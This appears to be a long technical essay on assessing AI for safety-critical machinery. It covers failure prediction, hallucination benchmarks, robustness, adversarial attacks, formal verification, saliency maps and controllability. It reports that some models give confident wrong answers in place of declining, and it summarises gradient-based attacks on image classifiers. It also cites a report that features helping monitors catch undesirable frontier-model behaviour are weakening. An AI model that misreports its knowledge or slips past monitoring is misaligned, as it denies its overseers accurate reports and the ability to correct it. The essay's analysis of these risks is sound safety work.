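Engineers can fix the order of additions, though this usually slows the computation. Repeatable answers make faults easier to reproduce, but they don't help a user decide which answers to believe. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, calls this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. A system that is usually right is still untrustworthy if nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. One practitioner who modernises company software reported not trusting AI at all and relying on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates.

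### Forecasting success one task at a time

Zhou and colleagues want to predict, before a system runs, which of its outputs will be wrong. They call the predictor an assessor. It can be a separate model trained on past tasks labelled by whether the main system succeeded. In one of their examples, a data team has four language models at different prices. For each task, the team uses the assessor to choose the cheapest model predicted to succeed, and rejects the task if no model seems good enough.

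*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) develops the idea by comparing what a task demands with what a model can do. It uses 18 scoring guides to place tasks on general scales, then builds an ability profile for each model from its results. An assessor uses the demand levels to forecast success on new tasks. *Scales++* (2025) reuses most of the scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale.

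A simplified assessor with one scale could use this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

A model with ability 4 would then have an 88% chance on a task with demand 2, and a 27% chance on a task with demand 5. An average score over both tasks would hide that difference. The real assessors combine many scales, so they can account for a model that is strong in chemistry but fails a chemistry question that also requires difficult spatial reasoning.

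*General Scales* reports high predictive power on unseen tasks, including tasks from benchmarks that the assessor was not trained on. This is better evidence than a good fit to familiar tests, and it directly addresses the "8 out of 10" problem. The method is less convincing for a safety function. An assessor can predict most results correctly and still miss the rare failures that matter, and its forecasts depend on another language model's ratings of the tasks' demands. A repair assistant could use an assessor to pass difficult fault codes to a technician, but no comparable scales exist for detecting fitters half hidden by pallets.

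### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A model that declined to answer whenever it didn't know would need no assessor for factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability, *AA-Omniscience*, for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a revised version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

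Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. The lowest rate on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of roughly 57%, calculated from its published scores.

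Models that answer more questions correctly are not necessarily better at declining to answer the ones they don't know. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate of wrong answers on the test, 8%.

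Which kind of model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In a hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers. A model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would give 2, but would leave 48 unanswered. If a wrong repair instruction could injure a technician and an unanswered question only means a phone call, the less knowledgeable model may be the better choice.

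These rates are also hard to carry over to another product or version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cut the rate from 92% to 51% on the older test, with only a modest rise in accuracy. OpenAI's launch post for the same model first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documented from archived copies. The 2% and 51% rates must measure different things. A manufacturer that uses the model for fault codes would need a third measurement, based on questions about its own machines.

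### Forecasts or bounds?

Some experts hold that a safety case needs predictions of what the system will do. Rueß and Burton describe deterministic behaviour as the basis on which engineers test conventional systems, because passing a test is weak evidence if the next run can go differently. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, requires systems that interact or cooperate with people to act predictably. Zhou and colleagues add that a driver who is supposed to take over from a self-driving car can make matters worse if they cannot tell early enough when conditions are becoming too difficult.

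The opposing position is that safety requires only a bound on harmful outputs, which the random relay would fully meet. Zhou and colleagues themselves argue that passengers need to forecast only whether the car will arrive safely, not every turn it makes. They expect safe arrival to be easier to forecast than the full behaviour, since many different routes and braking points lead to it. Rueß and Burton's set of safe states similarly leaves the choice of action open.

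The case for bounds is stronger for the blade. Workers are safe if the detector almost never misses them, even if nobody can predict what score it will give to a coat on a hook. But someone has to justify the bound. The relay's failure rate follows from a known mechanism, while the detector's has to be estimated by testing. That would take an impractical number of hours, and the results would apply only to conditions like those tested. A detector could also meet a bound on its average miss rate even if all its misses were of kneeling fitters. So the manufacturer needs to predict the scenes in which misses concentrate, though not the score for every image.

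A worker who takes panels from a robot arm has to know where the arm will move next to keep their hands out of its way. That would be very difficult if the arm took a different path each time, even if it stayed within its permitted space.

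## Robustness: does acceptable behaviour survive disturbance?

The detector has to do the same job when winter coats, dust on the lens or low sun change the images it receives. It is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable under such changes. Nobody can test whether it is robust until the manufacturer states which behaviour has to stay acceptable, under which disturbances, and how strong those disturbances may be.

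*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The property that must stay stable depends on which errors do harm. In the paper's examples, a video filter for children should let nothing harmful through even if it blocks some good videos, and a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. For the blade, that property is the share of entries the detector misses. A complete claim might be that, with dust on up to 5% of the lens, the detector misses at most one entry in ten million.

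### Two definitions

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No camera-based detector could meet this description literally, because none works with its lens covered. The draft makes the wording usable by requiring developers to state the intended conditions, the disturbances and the pass threshold before they test.

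Researchers who work on neural networks usually mean something narrower, which *Reluplex* (2017) calls local robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is one image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) is the class that the network assigns to it. The inputs within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around it. Researchers often measure distance as the largest change in any single pixel value. Under this measure, ε = 2/255 allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

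The ISO/IEC wording concerns performance over many inputs, so testers have to know the right answers. The mathematical definition requires only that the answer for one input stay the same throughout an ε-ball around it. This requirement is precise enough to prove, but the ball contains only some disturbances, such as faint noise across the whole image. It excludes a small black smear, which changes a few pixels by far more than two steps.

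The ISO/IEC 24029 series does not yet specify what a manufacturer must show. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of methods but sets no requirements. Part 2 covers mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical testing, is still a draft, though ISO/IEC lists its vote as closed. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 was the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by late 2025, although the AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be robust.

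### Accuracy, reliability and security

Accuracy is how often a model is right, usually measured in ordinary conditions. Suppose detector A finds 99.9% of people through a clean lens and 99% through a dusty one, while detector B finds 95% through either. If testers measure robustness by the drop in performance, as ISO/IEC's draft suggests, B is more robust because its performance doesn't drop. But A is the better choice even with a dusty lens, because it still finds more people. The safety requirement for the blade should therefore limit how many people the detector misses under each disturbance, regardless of how much its performance drops.

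Reliability is broader than robustness. A detector that copes perfectly with glare is still unreliable if its cable comes loose every month. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) places robustness under reliability, alongside reliable behaviour in standard cases, and puts safety and security under a separate heading. Security overlaps with robustness when someone manipulates what the camera records, but it also includes attacks that don't touch the input, such as replacing the model file.

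### Dirt, glare and blur

Testers measure robustness to natural disturbances by comparing results on clean and disturbed inputs. ISO/IEC's draft requires them to examine each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because one disturbance can worsen the effect of another. Dust on a lens scatters sunlight, for example, so the detector might miss 10 of 10,000 recorded entries through a clean lens, 14 through a dusty one and 15 in low sun, but 90 when a dusty lens faces the sun.

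Hu and colleagues estimated a drop of less than half a percentage point for ResNet50 under noise, which would be a good result for sorting photographs. For the blade, an extra half a percentage point of missed entries would be 50,000 times the permitted rate of one in ten million.

Natural disturbances also tend to last. A smear can hide the same person in all five images that the controller checks, so the 4% limit on misses per image would be far too high.

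Mathematical proofs about physical disturbances cover much smaller changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks. One set of problems concerns networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A camera mounted on the machine would probably shake more than that whenever the blade started.

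### Changes in the population of inputs

The population of inputs changes when a factory issues new overalls or the manufacturer sells the machine abroad, even if every image is clear. Testers measure the effect by comparing performance on samples from the old and new populations.

Ladner and colleagues report results for small networks that developers trained on German traffic signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese ones. The Belgian and Chinese tests covered only sign types that also appear in the German set, which were 23 of the 62 Belgian types and 15 of the 58 Chinese types.

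| Network's image size | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The larger network's error rate rises from about 3.6% on German signs to 18.5% on Chinese ones, although it was trained on every type of sign in the test. Part of the rise may come from the selection of sign types, because the German test covers 43 and the Chinese test only 15. The ranking of the two networks reverses between German and Chinese signs, so a buyer has to know where the product will operate before choosing one.

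ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes unusual conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a German speech recogniser, a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. A change in proportions can also matter, such as when developers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men. The manufacturer can calculate the effect of such a change if it knows the error rate for each group, as in the workshop where a third of entrants kneel. If the entrants wear new overalls, however, the manufacturer needs new test images.

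Someone also has to detect the change. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of features, then statistically test whether each feature differs between recent images and a reference set. With 50 features and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, two or three tests would, on average, signal a change when the images hadn't changed. Dividing the 5% by 50 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. These tests need no labels, but they would signal a change when new overalls appeared even if the detector handled them perfectly, so Schweighofer and colleagues also measure performance.

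### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker looks for the worst disturbance within a limit. Schweighofer and colleagues write this as choosing a change δ to the input x that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. L measures how badly the output of the network f fits the true label y. A typical attack program calculates how L responds to each pixel value, shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases L, and repeats.

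Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing each value moves the score by 0.00001, and an attacker chooses the changes so that they all move it in the same direction, the score moves by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.004. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

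A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better one may succeed. Schweighofer and colleagues note that defences are still weak against attacks designed to defeat them. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that distance, while a proof shows a distance within which it is. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) recommends using both to put upper and lower bounds on the true limit.

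The verification competition includes six image classifiers that developers trained specifically to resist manipulation. For each classifier, a program called α,β-CROWN tried to prove, for each of 10,000 test images, that no permitted change would cause a wrong answer. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 dataset consists of very small pictures in ten classes, and the TinyImageNet dataset has 200 classes.

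| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Right on unaltered images | Provably right under any permitted change | Program ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
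| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Researchers often use a limit of 8/255 because people hardly notice changes that small. At that limit, the better network is provably right on little more than a third of the pictures.

Not every product needs this kind of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues consider it crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. In the workshop, an operator tired of false stops is more likely to tape over the lens than to calculate changes to pixel values, and tape changes the image far more than any ε-ball in the table allows.

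### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification covers every input in a region, including those that nobody tests. For example, a tiny network might output max(0, 2a − b) and stop the blade when the output exceeds 0.5. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.9. The blade therefore stops for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

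Larger networks chain together many units of this kind, called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once a program fixes which units output zero, the remaining calculation is linear, and the program can check it exactly. But with 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* introduced a program that splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Fixing about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others. The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft computers. They then found that 45 networks could represent the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs,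 which are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network recommends a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports "clear of conflict".

The program proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took around 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property as written.

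Local robustness varied between inputs. At one of five test points, the program found a change of 0.05 that altered the advice, but proved that no change up to 0.025 could. At another, it took four hours to prove that the advice was stable for changes up to 0.1. Verification is much faster now. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days.

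The blade detector is harder to verify than ACAS Xu. ISO/IEC (2023) explains in Part 2 of the 24029 series that developers can state properties for all valid inputs when each input variable has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. No range of pixel values means "a person is kneeling behind a pallet", so developers verify small regions around individual test images. The guarantees do not cover images outside those regions.

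The competition also shows that verification still has to scale much further. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, but the organisers set only 18 problems for it, and some of those change only one pixel. The object detector most like the blade's takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its developers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which no tool was both scalable and complete, meaning certain to reach an answer eventually. The paper's own method pairs a network with a table that corrects the network's known errors.

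Verification programs also have bugs. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors. NeuralSAT came fourth, with 2,637 solved and 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. An assessor who accepts a proof for the blade therefore also needs evidence that the program that produced it is sound.

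### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks too large to verify. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on each copy and take the most common class as the answer.
3. Use the counts to estimate a lower limit, pA, on the probability of that class and an upper limit, pB, on the probability of the runner-up.
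4. Calculate R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The majority answer then stays the same for any altered image within distance R, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If noise carries an image across a straight boundary between two classes one time in ten, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A straight boundary is the worst case, so any other boundary that gives the same probabilities is at least that far away.

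A distance of 0.64 is small for an image. Turning one mid-grey pixel black changes each of its three colour values by 0.5, a distance of 0.87, so the guarantee would not cover a speck of dirt one pixel wide. More noise increases R if pA stays the same, but also makes people harder to detect.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer. With 1,000 copies of each image and 20 images a second, the detector would have to run the network 20,000 times a second. Each guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because pA and pB are estimated from a sample.

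Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom describe an alternative that needs less computation. Developers build a network whose score changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs, where K is called a Lipschitz constant. With K = 1, a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.4 can reverse the decision. The researchers suggest handing over to a fallback system or a person when this margin is too small.

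### Stable and wrong

None of these guarantees requires the network's answer to be right, because the condition f(x′) = f(x) does not include the true label. A model that always answers "no person" is robust at every input and for every ε. Similarly, suppose the detector gives a score of 0.05 to an image of a fitter half hidden by a pallet, and a program proves that no change within ε can raise the score above the threshold. The detector is then provably robust at that image, but it will miss the fitter under every permitted disturbance.

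The competition's table avoids this problem by counting an image only if the network's output is both correct and stable. This check needs labelled images, which are available in testing but not in operation. In operation, a wide safety margin could therefore belong to either a correct detection or a confident miss.

Disturbances that lower the score also matter more than those that raise it, because missing a person is worse than stopping the blade unnecessarily. The manufacturer could therefore require that no permitted disturbance brings the score below the threshold for any test image with a person in the danger zone, and set a looser limit on unnecessary stops.

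### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the competition's results, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 classifies 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the one trained for 8/255 classifies 57% correctly. One explanation is that networks gain accuracy from faint patterns that are useful on average but easy for an attacker to reverse, and that training against manipulation leads them to ignore these patterns.

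How much accuracy a network loses when it is made more robust depends on design choices. Tamponi and colleagues cite work in which some network architectures balanced accuracy and robustness better than others. They also cite studies in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, raised accuracy but made some models easier to attack. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that limiting the Lipschitz constant has improved both resistance to attacks and performance on new data. In the competition's table, the wide TinyImageNet network is slightly better than the standard one on both measures.

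Limits of the proof method can also look like a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one on unaltered images but provably right on fewer altered ones, 60% against 66%. However, the program ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wide network and 7% for the standard one. If the networks were robust on all those images, the totals would be about 75% and 73%, and the wide network would be better on both measures.

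Mathematically, the two goals conflict only when images that need different answers are close together. If every image with a person differs from every image without one by more than 2ε, their ε-balls do not overlap, and some classifier is both right and stable on all of them, though training may not find it. But a dark glove on a dark floor may differ from the bare floor by less than 8/255 at every pixel. A detector that is right about the bare floor and stable within 8/255 must miss the glove. Painting the floor a lighter colour would remove this conflict, but no training method can.

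## Transparency: what can an assessor see, and does seeing help?

An assessor can find out whether the detector will miss a dark glove on a dark floor by testing it with gloves or by checking whether the training images include any. Checking the images requires transparency, because the assessor needs access to them or a description of them. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than any other principle. Transparency can mean at least four different things, and a product can have one without the others.

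| Kind of transparency | What it would be for the detector | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data and development | Sources of the training images, labelling instructions, test results | The assessor |
| A model that people can read | The complete rule for deciding that an image contains a person | The assessor, and engineers looking for faults |
| An explanation of one output, produced afterwards | A heat map of the pixels that affected one score | Engineers, and an operator who asks why the blade stopped |
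| Records kept during operation | Images, scores and stop signals, with times | The accident investigator |

An assessor who has every parameter of the detector's network still cannot work out its behaviour from them. Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting their standard had trouble deciding whether such a system counts as transparent.

### Different levels for different people

That standard, which the engineering association IEEE later adopted as IEEE 7001, defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that the recipient can understand. The 2021 draft has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the feature required at a given level is present. These are shortened versions of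 the levels for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
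| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level of transparency for investigators builds on the previous one, while a designer can choose among the levels for users. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system. At higher levels, they may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and, for systems that learn, details of the contents and origin of the training data.

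For the detector, the training data may be the most useful item on that list. If only 40 of the 12,000 images of people show someone kneeling, the assessor knows to test that posture first, without understanding anything about the network.

To find out why the blade hit someone, an investigator needs the images from the seconds before. At 20 colour images a second, each of 224 × 224 pixels, uncompressed recordings fill about 260 gigabytes a day, so a manufacturer might save images only when the blade stops. That log would include every false stop but no near misses, because the detector sends no stop signal when it fails to detect someone. Keeping only the last ten minutes takes less than two gigabytes, but someone has to notice the near miss in time to save the images.

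A product built on a language model can also log the model's written reasoning as it works through a task. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch undesirable behaviour by frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a detector with a good manual but no log would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want a risk assessment to set the level for each group. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, investigators get level 3 but not the reasons for the robot's decisions, because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

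### Does a safety case need an explanation?

The German transport-safety network SafeTRANS treats missing explanations as a main obstacle to using AI in safety-critical products. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) puts its case as a series of questions, which amount to this argument:

1. Nobody should rely on a system for a safety decision without good grounds for trusting it.
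2. Those grounds have to include the reasons for its decisions, since a model can pass its tests for a reason that fails elsewhere.
3. After a dangerous failure, engineers have to understand the cause before they can show that they have removed it.
4. A person who supervises the system has to be able to challenge its decisions, which takes an explanation that the person can grasp in the time available.
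5. So nobody can show that a system is safe if its reasons are hidden.

The fourth premise does not apply to the blade, because nobody can read an explanation in the 0.3 seconds before the stop signal is due. (Whether a person can intervene at all is a question of controllability.)

The third premise is stronger, and Lee and colleagues describe a form of safety argument based on it. Engineers record the failures, test competing hypotheses about the cause, apply a remedy and show that the hazard has gone. Suppose the detector misses three fitters, all in the evening and none wearing a high-visibility vest. The cause could be poor light or the missing vests. The engineers photograph the same fitters with and without vests, by day and in the evening, and find that the detector misses them when they aren't wearing vests, whatever the light. They retrain the model on more people without vests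 and repeat the test. The engineers found this causal explanation by changing the scene and checking the score, without having to examine the network's internals.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. People often accept things they do not understand because tests show that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is a closer precedent. It presents a complete safety case, written by the developers of a pedestrian detector whose models do not explain their outputs, though the detector brakes only a simulated car. Two members of Germany's accreditation body argue in the proceedings of the *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (2025) that certifiers have to assess complex models indirectly, by examining how the company manages its AI systems and by monitoring the product in use.

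The weakness of the testing view is the amount of testing it needs. A drug trial with a few thousand patients can show that a side effect is rarer than one in a thousand. The blade's detector is allowed to miss at most one entry in ten million, which takes far more tests to show, and the results hold only for scenes like those tested. But an explanation of how the detector works can't supply the failure rate either. An assessor who learned that it responds to the outlines of heads and shoulders would know to test it on people bent double, but wouldn't know how often it misses them.

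Explanations probably help most in deciding what to test. *AI Certification* (Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, 2025) summarises 15 interviews with experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts found the methods useful for spotting errors such as biases, and sometimes for communicating with one another, but not for settling whether a model is safe to use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) builds explanations into a safety argument for a system that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator, and finds that the explanations contribute evidence but are not enough to assure safety.

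### The case for using only readable models

Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude instead that developers should avoid opaque models where stakes are high, rather than try to explain them. If a simple explanation matched the network on every input, the manufacturer could use it in place of the network. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. For example, a readable rule that agrees with the detector on 99% of images could disagree on exactly the 1% that show kneeling fitters. SafeTRANS raises a related worry, that a full account of a model's reasoning might be as complex as the model.

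An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it leads an engineer to suspect the vests, and a readable model is not always available. The decision tree in the die-casting plant is readable because each of its inputs is a sensor reading with a meaning. A tree that took pixels as inputs would contain rules such as "if pixel 30,412 is darker than 0.3, go left". An assessor could follow those rules step by step without learning what the tree classifies as a person.

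The argument is more persuasive as a reason to change the task. If the factory moves the pallet route away from the blade, it can replace person detection with a rule that stops the blade for any object, and an assessor can read that rule in full.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

Researchers have several ways to produce a heat map, or saliency map. The simplest uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

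Here x is the image and S is the score for one class, such as "person". If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the map has the value 0.2 at that pixel. Other methods modify or combine gradients to get cleaner maps. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values as it works back through the network.

A saliency map that explains a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer or block at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

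| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | It changed substantially |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | It hardly changed, even when every parameter was random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The object stayed visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class was lost |

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Several methods still produced plausible maps for these networks, clearly highlighting the strokes of a handwritten zero. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both tests.

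A two-pixel example shows how a map can look right whatever the model has learned. Let the score be S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the first pixel is part of a white digit (x₁ = 1) and the second is black background (x₂ = 0). With learned parameters w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.5, the gradient map is (0.8, 0.5), and multiplying it by the input gives (0.8, 0). If we replace these parameters with random values, −0.3 and 0.9, the gradient map becomes (−0.3, 0.9), but the product is (−0.3, 0). Anyone who looks only at which pixels are nonzero in the product will see the digit both times, because the background is multiplied by zero.

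Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without being trained. An assessor who saw a neat outline of a fitter could easily mistake it for evidence that the model had recognised the fitter.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing these tests the bare minimum, and passing them does not make a map faithful. A program that drew random blotches, using the model's parameters to choose their positions, would pass the first test perfectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed so that people can trace its answers to patches of the image. Its maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its parameters, which they take as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This result rules out the failure found in 2018,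 but it does not show that every highlighted patch affected the answer as much as the map suggests.

There is still no accepted way to show that an explanation of an AI system's behaviour is correct. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* noted in 2021 that concrete methods for doing so were lacking, and experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues said that judging explanations objectively was difficult or impossible. In 2026, Lee and colleagues listed interpretability studies as evidence for causal safety arguments, alongside incident analyses and checks that a remedy has worked.

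### A heat map over the danger zone

Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.9 to an image of a fitter in a high-visibility vest, and the heat map is brightest over the fitter's chest. The assessor learns that the score probably depends more on that region than on the pallet behind it. If the map had been brightest over a wall sign that appeared in most of the training images with people, the assessor would have found a serious fault.

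Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, point out that heat maps show where a model found something relevant but not whether shape or texture counted. For example, a network that detects people and one that detects vests could both highlight the chest of a person wearing a vest. To tell them apart, the assessor can recolour the vest grey and run the network again. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the colour mattered, at least in this image.

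The methods that passed the 2018 tests work poorly for small body parts. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid. In a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a hand may share a cell with the panel it is holding. The plain gradient gives a value for every pixel, but the resulting picture is often too speckled to read.

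Heat maps are least informative about missed detections, the failures that matter most. When the detector misses a fitter behind a pallet, an engineer can still make a map for the low "person" score, but the map might only show faint highlighting over the fitter's boots, which doesn't explain why they weren't enough for a detection. The engineer also has to know about the miss before making the map. An assessor who reviews only maps of successful detections sees only cases in which the blade would have stopped. Those maps may even do harm, since Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

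## Controllability: can someone or something intervene in time?

Controllability is how far a person or another device can intervene in time to prevent harm. If the detector misses someone, an operator who trusts it too much may be slow to press the stop button, and the button only helps if the blade stops before it reaches the fitter. Engineers also define controllability in other ways, so a product can be controllable by one definition but not by another.

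### Three technical meanings

In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Imagine a trolley on a straight track, with position p in metres and speed v in metres per second. Once a second, a motor can change the speed by u:

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u

If the trolley starts at rest at position 0, changing its speed by u₁ and then by u₂ puts it at position u₁ with speed u₁ + u₂. To bring it to 3 metres with a speed of 1, the motor adds 3 and then subtracts 2. Two steps are enough to reach any other combination of position and speed, so the trolley is controllable. A linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with n state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This basic definition includes no limit on the strength of the inputs and no criterion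 for harm, so a trolley whose motor was too weak to stop it before the end of the track would still count as controllable.

In ISO 26262, controllability is people's ability to avoid harm after a fault. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by the severity of the injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and controllability. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that the controllability rating assumes average drivers, but other people's reactions, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the way, can count too.

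| Class | Who could avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers or other people involved |
| C2 | Between 90% and 99% |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% |

The class affects how strict the development rules are. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C, and C3 to level D, the strictest on the standard's scale from A to D. According to EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the class is always C3 when there is no human driver.

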